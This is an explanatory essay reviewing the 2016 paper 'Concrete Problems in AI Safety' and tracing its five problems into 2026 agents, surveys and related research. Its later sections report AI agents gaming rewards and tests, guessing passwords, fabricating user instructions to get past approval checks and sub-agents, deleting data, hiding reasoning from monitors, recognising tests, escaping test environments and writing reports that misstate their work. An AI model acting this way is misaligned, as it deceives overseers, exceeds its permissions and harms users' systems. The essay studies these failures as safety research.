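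In the same post's count, 25 preprints from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025 match terms for RLHF and related methods. Many of these may have little to do with safety, since companies now routinely use RLHF to train chatbots. Keyword counts can also be too low. The post's count includes almost nothing on agent foundations before 2024 because the research is older than the name. Similarly, a search for "reward hacking" would miss papers that use DeepMind's term, "specification gaming".

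### Safety, ethics and the labs' own papers

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between safety research and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and looked at the 4,564 authors who had written at least two. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. The 2016 paper made a similar distinction by leaving fairness outside its main subject, but the study has no data from before 2020 that could show whether the paper contributed to the later division.

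*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) included papers that conference counts miss. It compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, most of which were gathered from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The sample includes OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Research and Anthropic. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers dealt more with anticipating risks from capabilities AI systems might develop. Both groups of papers raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

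This sample is closer to what the laboratories published, but it mixes their papers with those of universities and non-profits. It also leaves out blog posts, where OpenAI had announced the boat race. To see whether the 2016 paper changed one laboratory's research, someone would have to classify that laboratory's papers year by year, starting before June 2016. Even then, published papers would cover only the projects that succeeded well enough to write up.

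### What researchers find persuasive

Amodei and his co-authors used the language of machine learning partly to suit their readers. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested whether such readers prefer that language. About 28 randomly selected authors from three large machine-learning conferences went through the same eight essays and talks in a set order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns did not report a response rate.

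The 2016 paper was not among the eight, but three of its authors had each written or given one of them. Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" came first overall, an essay by Schulman came in the middle, and a talk by Christiano came lower. An essay by Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, did worst. In their comments, participants said they wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers, and that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" meets most of these wishes, but it contains no experiments.

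Several readers of Gates and Burns pointed out that liking a text is different from changing one's mind. The part of Steinhardt's series that participants read discusses AI risk mostly in its last post, so it may have scored well because it contained little that they would dispute. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish it and "go on with their career unaffected". Another suspected that participants were responding to the authors' status and suggested repeating the test with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status mattered. Olah seems to have assumed the same in 2016, when he looked for credible co-authors.

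Other surveys show that many researchers approve of safety work in general. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. A strong majority thought safety research should be a priority. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

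But many of Field's respondents knew little about the research itself. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at one machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies (roughly 10%). Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Scalable oversight was the only one of the five problems on the list, and 58% of all respondents and 63% of academics had never heard the term or had only heard of it. Some standard technical terms were only a little more familiar. For example, 41% of all respondents had never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, or had only heard of them. People interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, in which case familiarity in the wider field was even lower.

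The meaning of "scalable oversight" has also changed since 2016. Field defines it as ways to control and evaluate systems as they become more capable than people. In the 2016 paper, it applied to any system, even an office-cleaning robot. Someone who knows the term today may have learned it from later work without reading the 2016 paper.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 26 people, so 15% is about four of them. The sample also included safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they had probably learned the vocabulary because they were already worried about AI risk.

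Field's survey included an experiment that could separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by Russell on AI alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change.

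None of the four texts was a technical research agenda or a report of a real system misbehaving. To compare restating the problem directly with demonstrating it, someone could give one group the general argument that agents will exploit a badly chosen reward, show another group the video of the boat going in circles, and check, perhaps a year later, whether anyone in either group had started work on the problem.

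Field based the nine statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 interviews with Gates. According to the *AI Risk Discussions* website, Gates held 97 such interviews in February and March 2022. The interviews are a good record of how researchers respond to the arguments about AI risk in conversation, but researchers may respond to them without changing their work.

### How the community formed

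These paper counts and surveys don't directly measure how laboratories choose their priorities. A research director may fund work that most conference authors have never heard of, and a new employee may arrive with a topic already chosen. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, comes closer to these decisions by studying the community from which many safety researchers come.

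They argue that people interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace this community to the early 2000s and examine four activities that sustain it: career advice and online forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They introduce the argument with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings.

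The student is an illustrative example, but the path resembles Krakovna's from the rationality community to DeepMind. A paper such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may give someone like this a research topic after they have already decided to work on safety. That would still be influence, but of a different kind from convincing the sceptics Amodei had in mind. Because the four activities reinforce one another, their analysis can't isolate the effect of a single paper.

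Ahmed has also worked on a separate interview study of alignment researchers. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) advertised a May 2025 talk that would include preliminary findings. CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, described the subject as the emerging work practices of people in the field. Interviews like these could reveal how a laboratory chose its research if the interviewees had taken part in the decision and were asked what else they had considered.

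## The five problems in deployed systems, 2023 to 2026

Amodei and colleagues expected their five problems to matter more as agents became more complex and acted with less supervision. That forecast can now be checked, because companies sell language models to the public, along with agents that write software and operate computers. If the failures on the list did happen, the list could be useful even if few people read it. A correct forecast would show that six researchers could identify real failures in advance without running an experiment, though not that the paper influenced anyone.

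### Reward hacking

Most of the evidence on reward hacking comes from coding agents, largely because of how companies train them. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of a real software project from before the bug was fixed. It earns a reward if its repair passes hidden tests. No person has to judge the repair, so a company can do this on a huge scale. But a repair can pass the tests without being correct, and the original programmers' repair may still be somewhere on the machine.

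While building training tasks for coding agents, Gui (2026, *Coding or Cheating?*) noticed in records of the hardest tasks that models were searching for the answer instead of working it out. Gui then removed all later versions of the code from the test machine, cut off its network, and gave models from Anthropic and several Chinese companies 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects. Nearly all the models still searched for the answer, first in the project's history and then in the rest of the machine. They seldom did so on easy problems. Some identified the setup as a test and continued searching anyway.

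As with the boat race, nobody had planned this discovery, and this time it involved commercial models. But Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke the behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

Companies can measure how often training rewards cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for two versions of a model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives figures for a large family of coding tasks. Another Claude model screened the training episodes and judged that Mythos 5.1 had cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of them, though attempts to cheat were far more common. The rate of rewarded cheating for earlier models was between 0.12% and 0.44%. Even at 0.06%, a training run of a million such episodes would reward cheating about 600 times.

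Anthropic had more trouble with tasks in which a model operates a desktop computer. Some of these opened on a login page and gave the model no password, so training rewarded it for guessing common ones such as "admin123". In a new test with a login page, every Claude model tried to guess a password in every attempt. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use training environments. About half rewarded hacking or made it possible, and the company removed them from future training runs until it could improve them.

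Other groups have measured reward hacking outside training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by Kunvar Thaman, tested models from several companies on tasks that require software tools. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by Rogero that MIRI published, collects results from the coding-tool company Cursor, the research group Transluce and METR, a non-profit that tests new models. MIRI has argued for years that advanced AI is dangerous, which is a reason for some caution about the survey's selection of results.

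| Setting | What the testers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on coding tasks, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Cheating that earned a reward | About 0.06% of episodes | Anthropic |
| Training on coding tasks, recent Claude models | Attempts to cheat | Roughly 20% to 28% of episodes | Anthropic |
| Unfamiliar computer-use tasks, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Reward hacking | About 15% | Anthropic |
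| Tasks with software tools, many models | Exploits | From 0% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
| An early version of the benchmark MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to hack | About 80% | METR, cited by Rogero |
| The coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful repairs that retrieved a known answer | 63% | Cursor, cited by Rogero |
| Real users' coding sessions | Severe cases of overstating success or weakening checks | Nearly 2% | Transluce, cited by Rogero |

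These figures measure different things, so their average would not mean much. Even for a single model, the rate depends on the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that, in a test of 21 games with deliberate loopholes, a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict what it did in another. The last row of the table matters most to customers because nobody had set up those sessions as a test.

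Reward hacking has become common, as Amodei and colleagues predicted. According to Rogero, METR found it increasingly evident in leading models by mid-2025. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do it more. Rogero cites two studies that generally found they do, with exceptions for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third study Rogero cites found the opposite. Gui regards the behaviour as a shortcut that models learn from badly prepared training tasks, not a sign of intelligence. If so, careful engineering could remove much of it, although new models keep finding loopholes that older ones missed.

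Some of the general causes in the 2016 paper, including feedback loops, have also appeared in products. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which also mentioned the creatures.

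### Scalable oversight

One of the paper's suggestions for this problem, a reward model trained on human judgements, has been used in products. A rater sees two or more answers to the same request and says which is better. After the 2017 experiments, OpenAI's researchers applied the method to language models. In 2022 the company used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions better, and later that year to train ChatGPT.

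Training chatbots on human preferences is known to encourage flattery. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers, and 60% of the time they prefer the one that agrees with their opinions. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, the reward model would learn to score that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that only maximised this reward would agree with people every time, even though the raters' preference was slight. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

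In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for better ways to measure and prevent "sycophancy", such as a model's support for a user's harmful beliefs. The 2016 paper's cleaning robot, which learns from whether the user seems happy, has almost the same problem.

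RLHF also works less well on long tasks than in conversation. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in November 2025 that models that learned to reward hack became much more prone to deception and sabotage, and that RLHF corrected this in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

In 2016 the main difficulty was that oversight took too much time, though a person could still judge whether an office was clean. An agent's work on a large program may be too long or too technical for the person who asked for it to judge at all. Developers have responded by using AI systems to check other AI systems, including in safety tests. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that people may then struggle to understand and verify those checks.

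Anthropic's system card is an example of this arrangement. A Claude model judged which training episodes involved cheating. Another, Mythos 5, compared a draft of the card's alignment chapter with the company's internal messages and called it accurate, with some reservations about what the company had left out. Anthropic also tested whether its models grade their own work generously, and found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient when told that Claude had written the transcripts. Such a bias is hard to remove by adding more judges from the same family of models, just as the paper's combined rewards fail when the same trick works on all of them.

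Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read it. But Rogero cites research by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showing that training a model to satisfy such a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning and keep hacking.

Delegation can cause problems other than those the 2016 paper warned of in its footnote on sub-agents. In one case Anthropic caught, a sub-agent was more careful than the main agent, Fable 5.1, and refused to act on a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new sub-agent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and did not want to confirm again. The user had typed only the word "post". A separate safeguard blocked the command.

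### Side effects

Data deletion is now the most familiar kind of damage caused by AI agents. In April, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that an agent in Cursor's coding tool had deleted a company's database in nine seconds. In July, Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian security site, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a working database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups restored only some of the data.

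TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* apparently covers the same event. Junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another, so a program that deletes the contents of one folder can also delete files in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent with access to a production server.

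These are press accounts of single cases, and some are secondhand. Larger collections exist, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from a high number. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, which would exclude an agent that simply mistook one database for another.

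Some of these accidents also differ from the broken vase, which the robot's objective function ignored. By Antipov's account, Opus 5 was wrong about what it was deleting, and a penalty on side effects might not have stopped it. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a database is a disposable copy, and the penalty for destroying a real one is 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 10 points, so the agent will delete the database if doing so earns more than 10. The junction case looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

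Anthropic found a closer match when it monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. The model was running an experiment that needed more computing power, and it could free some by deleting another job, but deletions required the user's explicit approval. The model supplied a quotation, which the user had never written, telling it to bypass the limit. As with the robot and the vase, the most direct way to reach the goal involved doing damage. Anthropic saw models get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

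Measuring this behaviour is harder than it was in a game such as SafeLife. Anthropic uses an investigator model to run each new model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, some of which continue real sessions where a model had behaved destructively or recklessly. The scores help to compare models, but Anthropic cautions that their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios.

The simplest protection is to limit what an agent can access. Withholding a password, for example, achieves much of what Amodei and colleagues wanted from a penalty on influence, without needing a formula. "Least privilege", the rule that an agent should have only the access its task requires, is the first of the ten principles for managing agents that accompany the Singapore Consensus.

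### Distributional shift and safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues mention language models once in their discussion of distributional shift. They worried that one might produce offensive text while confident that the text was harmless. Confident error is still a problem, now usually called "hallucination", or stating something false as fact. Chatbots still need the accurate confidence that the paper's speech project aimed for. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions without letting it look anything up. The model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 had, and it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower.

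Another part of the problem has almost reversed. In 2016 researchers worried that a system would not notice when real use differed from its training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Reweighting can't correct for this, because if a model can recognise every test, no test case resembles real use.

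Models still make the opposite mistake, as Opus 5 did when it mistook a working database for a test copy. Older kinds of distributional shift also persist in medicine. Rogero cites a 2018 study of systems that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan. The systems did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

A company's safety checks can also go out of date as its models change. Anthropic had used older models to look for loopholes in its computer-use environments, but those models were not capable enough to find some of them. It later improved the checks but did not recheck the older environments. Mythos 5.1 then encountered loopholes that the earlier tests had missed.

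Safe exploration has changed the most of the five problems. The paper's examples, such as epsilon-greedy exploration and robot helicopters, have little to do with training a language model. The model does most of its early learning from existing text, where it can't break anything. Its reinforcement learning then takes place largely in simulated computers, much as Amodei and colleagues recommended for robots.

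A simulation contains the damage an agent does while learning, but the agent keeps the habits it learned there. Anthropic found that some environments had rewarded destructive actions, and the password guessing carried over to tasks where training had not encouraged it. A simulation also contains damage only if the agent cannot get out. Rogero recounts that in 2026 some agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems.

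Exploration in the physical world remains a problem for self-driving cars, which still have to learn about real roads. It now gets less attention mainly at laboratories that switched from robots and games to language models.

### What the list left out

Amodei and colleagues named six related topics near the end of the paper and gave each a single question: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Several subjects that now take up much of the discussion appear only there or hardly at all:

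- Deception. The paper touches on it mainly in the cleaning robot's hidden messes and in its warning about trip wires. In METR's catalogue, 25 of the 44 incidents involve deception as well as actions beyond what the user had allowed. Anthropic found that in 0.18% of comparable training episodes, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what it had done.
- Goals acquired in training. None of the paper's categories covers a system that understands its situation well but has learned to want something other than its designer's objective. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, of what OpenAI's o3 does when a user's instructions conflict with what earns a high grade. It increasingly favoured the grade as training went on. This is evidence of a learned interest in reward, though not of a secret long-term plan.
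- Misuse. The paper asks in one line how to stop people from attacking others with machine-learning systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues make malicious use one of three main categories of risk, beside malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. All five of the 2016 problems belong under malfunctions.
- Interpretability. This is the paper's question about transparency. Anthropic now examines activity inside its models before release, and in Mythos 5.1 it found signs that the model knew it was in a test when it had not written so.
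- Loss of control. The paper barely discusses shutdown. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not ones that would be hard to stop.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reasonably left out misuse, because it was a paper about accidents. Leaving out deception is harder to justify, because a system that misleads its operators is doing something unintended and harmful. The subject was already known in 2016, and MIRI included it in its agenda that summer. But the paper focused on problems that could be studied in the systems of the day, which were too simple to deceive anyone in an interesting way.

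### Institutions and the people affected

Raji and Dobbe accept that the vocabulary of 2016 describes a range of real problems. Besides objecting to missing topics, they argue that this vocabulary directs attention to the developer's control over a system and away from the organisations and people around it. They support this with cases including the Uber crash and the failed Watson project.

Another case is the fatal crash of a Tesla Model S into a truck near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a few weeks before the paper appeared. The car's software had not distinguished the truck's white side from the sky. The car was interruptible, since the driver could have taken over at any time, but the driver was not ready to act. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's overreliance on automation and found that the car's use of the steering wheel to check the driver's attention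 was ineffective. Raji and Dobbe add that companies such as Tesla collect training data from cars on public roads, which exposes other people to the risks of the experiment.

Raji and Dobbe use the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of side effects. The contest exposed subscribers' private viewing records and led to a class-action lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise if US law had not given video records unusually strong protection. They argue that a company can know about a side effect and accept it because the harm falls on somebody else. In the formula for an impact penalty, the company chooses β, the weight on side effects, and the people who suffer them have no say. Raji and Dobbe also count the harms of building a system, such as low pay for the workers who label its data and the collection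 of millions of faces without regard for privacy.

Raji and Dobbe recommend that researchers study mistakes in everyday engineering, including integration and maintenance, and test their definitions of safety problems against real cases. They also think the people a system affects should help decide what counts as safe, rather than a small group of developers deciding alone. Dobbe has continued the criticism, most recently in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

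The best reply is that an accident can have both a technical and an institutional cause. The woman in Tempe would probably have lived if either Uber's software had recognised a pedestrian outside a crosswalk or the operator had been watching the road. Amodei and colleagues themselves wrote that good methods for side effects would "certainly not be a replacement for extensive testing" or for designers' attention to how each system might fail. The Netflix case is also a poor test of their classification, because the harm came from the company's release of data and not from anything a learning system did. A few chosen cases can't show what share of accidents has mainly institutional causes.

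The evidence from 2026 nevertheless supports much of what Raji and Dobbe say about engineering practice. Anthropic's faulty training environments stayed in use partly because nobody had rechecked them. The agent that reportedly deleted a television season could do so because it had access to the production server. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, with contributors from leading AI companies, conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They also conclude that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. None of the five problems covers the case where a developer has the remedy but doesn't apply it.

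## Comparison with warnings that began with an experiment

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated worries about advanced AI and described several failures years before they appeared in products. Other warnings about AI began with an experiment in which a real system went wrong.

A demonstration shows that a failure occurs in at least one system. Other researchers can then repeat it, measure how often the failure happens and test whether a remedy reduces it. A restatement helps researchers recognise an odd result as an example of a known problem, and it can make a subject respectable to work on. It can also describe failures that no existing system can produce. If restatement can substitute for demonstration, we would expect researchers to study a problem seriously, and laboratories to assign people to it, before anyone has made the failure happen.

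### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began with an experiment. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give a wrong label l of their choice. Every pixel had to stay in its normal range, from 0 to 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they used a program to minimise

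c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network gives the label l, and c determines how heavily the size of the change counts.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that small changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. This worked for every image tried on every network studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified half of them correctly. The altered digits often fooled other networks too. Those made to fool one network caused a smaller one to fail 20.3% of the time, while slightly larger random noise caused no errors.

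In the same paper, the researchers also mixed the altered images into a small network's training data, and its error rate on ordinary digits fell from about 1.6% to below 1.2%. A reader in 2013 could therefore see the failure, reproduce it, measure it and start work on a remedy.

Szegedy and colleagues presented their finding as a puzzle about neural networks, and others later connected it to AI safety. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued more broadly that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts". In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), six researchers, including Ian Goodfellow and Jack Clark, called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety". This wording, eight months after the 2016 paper, suggests that researchers at OpenAI had adopted that paper's vocabulary. They also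 cited *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017), which showed that tiny changes to the screen could make a Pong-playing agent move its paddle the wrong way.

Google Brain probably had no safety team, but it put considerable effort into adversarial examples. In 2017 it organised a contest for attacks and defences at a leading conference, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a larger contest. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain, and the sixth, Christiano, was then at OpenAI.

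In the proposed contest, a defender submits a program that labels each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or declines to answer. Attackers may submit any picture, as long as the human judges all agree on what it shows. A single confident mistake defeats the program, and the first program to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money. Brown and colleagues wrote that a system with no confident mistakes would be protected against "unintentional accidents" as well as attacks. Brown and Olsson's announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018), also mentioned medicine and other safety-critical uses. Avoiding confident mistakes is close to the goal that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described for its speech recogniser.

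The main contest apparently never started. It was to begin once someone had beaten a few fixed attacks in a warm-up, and a May 2024 copy of the project's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still describes the warm-up as under way. One of Google Brain's own entries scored 98.8% on its best test and 2.5% on its worst.

Nicholas Carlini, one of the contest's designers, kept a list of all papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018) put the total at more than 1,000 in a reading guide last updated in November 2019. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It was then nearly four times as long as the list of works citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Waseda University has since added 2,806 papers, but its automatic filter also lets in papers on other attacks, such as ways to get chatbots to break their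 rules.

The number of papers is a poor measure of progress. A typical defence paper reports how often a network still gives the right answer after an attack program has searched for the most damaging small change to each image. If the search is poor, the defence looks better than it is. Suppose small changes exist that would fool a network on 90 of 100 images, but the program finds them for only 40. The paper will then report 60% accuracy instead of 10%. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than reported. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) described spending two months with three colleagues breaking 13 more.

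Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google Brain, criticised a more basic assumption in most defence papers, that an attacker must start from a given image and change it only slightly. They looked for a real situation in which the change had to be undetectable but found no compelling one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The 2013 experiment had given the field a failure that was easy to reproduce and score, and many researchers kept studying it in that form whether or not it resembled a real threat.

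### Goals that arise in training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues began with a conceptual argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which MIRI supported. The danger they describe falls outside the 2016 paper's categories. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for good settings of a network. If the trained network is also an optimiser, they call it a "mesa-optimizer". Its objective may differ from the one its designers used in training, and they call the task of closing that gap "inner alignment".

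In their example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

Both objectives give the same score in every training maze, so training on those mazes cannot distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that has learned O_alt will skilfully navigate to the furniture. The designer's reward function was correct, so this is not reward hacking. It happens under distributional shift, but the agent remains competent, whereas the 2016 paper's discussion of distributional shift focused mostly on systems that perform badly on unfamiliar inputs without detecting the problem.

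A real agent did something very similar nearly two years later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, missing the coin. They counted these cases separately from those where the agent died or got stuck, which show only a lack of skill. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The more often they moved the coin in training, the less often the agents ran past it.

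Other researchers could now build on the result. A DeepMind team repeated it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere even if the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of each training level. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a simple baseline did so in 55.50%, a difference that the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava might explain. The same study tested a remedy in which an agent kept learning in the new levels without seeing any rewards, and this agent went back for coins it had missed.

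These experiments confirm only part of what Hubinger and colleagues argued. They define an optimiser by its internal workings, but the CoinRun tests looked at behaviour. An agent with a fixed habit of moving right would produce the same results without searching for anything. The tests also don't show deceptive alignment, because nothing suggests that the agent was hiding its goal. Hubinger was the lead author of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to deceive and found that the deception persisted through safety training. Because they trained the models to deceive on purpose, the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce deception.

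Hubinger and colleagues thank Christiano and Leike for comments, so researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind knew the argument in 2019. Yet DeepMind's replication came more than a year after the first CoinRun result, and *Sleeper Agents* came five years after the original paper. Either laboratory may have done earlier work that it didn't publish. Restating the argument did change some people's views without a demonstration of deception, since Steinhardt was taking deceptive alignment seriously by early 2022. It probably also influenced what the experimenters tested, because the moved coin closely resembles the blue door.

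### "AI Risk Demos"

What people learn from a demonstration depends on which system fails and how. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, raised this problem in *AI Risk Demos* (2016). The essay starts from a toy world that Armstrong proposed in September 2015, a 5-by-7 grid with six movable blocks. An agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, but the agent can park a block in front of the camera and then push in several more.

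Branwen built the grid and added DQN, the learning algorithm behind DeepMind's Atari agents. The agent discovered the trick after perhaps 100,000 attempts. DQN in this form does not plan, so it has to find a strategy by chance before it can learn to repeat it. If a trick takes eight particular moves in a row and the agent picks among four directions at random, it will succeed about once in 65,536 tries. Branwen feared that viewers would be reassured by this, thinking that any AI would have to misbehave clumsily many times first and that someone would notice and shut it down.

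An agent that plans would demonstrate the problem better. Given a model of the grid, it can simulate sequences of moves and discover the trick without trying it. Branwen suggested that such an agent might behave well when it could simulate 1,000 sequences and badly when it could simulate 10,000. It might also seem safe until its model of the world included its supervisor. These were proposals without results, but they point to a weakness in the boat race, where the boat misbehaved in full view of the researchers and they had plenty of time to stop it. The CoinRun agent is closer to what Branwen wanted, because it looked well behaved until somebody moved the coin.

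According to *A toy model of the treacherous turn*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested toy worlds for a different purpose: to let people analyse arguments about AI without loaded concepts such as "consciousness". A toy world of this kind restates an argument as a program. As with DeepMind's gridworlds, the designer has to write every assumption into the code, where a critic can find it, but also decides whether the failure is possible.

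### The five problems compared

The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can be compared while holding the authors, date and style of argument constant. The paper treated them similarly, but convincing demonstrations of them came at different times.

| Problem | Demonstrations | Research before June 2016 | Research afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Several before 2016, in speech and image recognition | Large | Large, though often classed as reliability instead of safety |
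| Safe exploration | Hardly needed, since random actions plainly can damage a robot | Large | Steady, then less prominent as laboratories turned to language models |
| Scalable oversight | A remedy that worked, in 2017 | Some | Large, and widely used in products |
| Reward hacking | A few curiosities, then the boat race in December 2016 | Little | Moderate, with much more once coding agents began to cheat |
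| Side effects | Staged in grids and games until agents began deleting users' data | Little | A short series of penalty methods |

The problems with early and obvious examples have the largest literatures, but this is only weak support for demonstration. Distributional shift and safe exploration had already been studied more than the other problems when the paper appeared, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged, and would probably have kept their larger literatures whatever it contained. Only the other three problems allow a fair comparison.

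No good count of papers exists for reward hacking, scalable oversight and side effects, but *'AI safety' tag*, a bibliography on Branwen's website, gives a rough indication. Ten of its dated titles from 2018 onward mention reward hacking or a related term, such as reward tampering or Goodhart's law. Two mention scalable oversight, and none mention side effects. The count is rough because the entries were selected for one person's site and reward hacking has more synonyms to search for than the other two. Even so, reward hacking appears more often than side effects, as one would expect if demonstrations attract research.

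Scalable oversight is an exception, because the human-preference experiments are best known for a success and nobody had first shown a spectacular failure of oversight. The later growth of RLHF suggests that a working remedy can attract more people than a convincing example of harm, at least if the remedy also improves a product.

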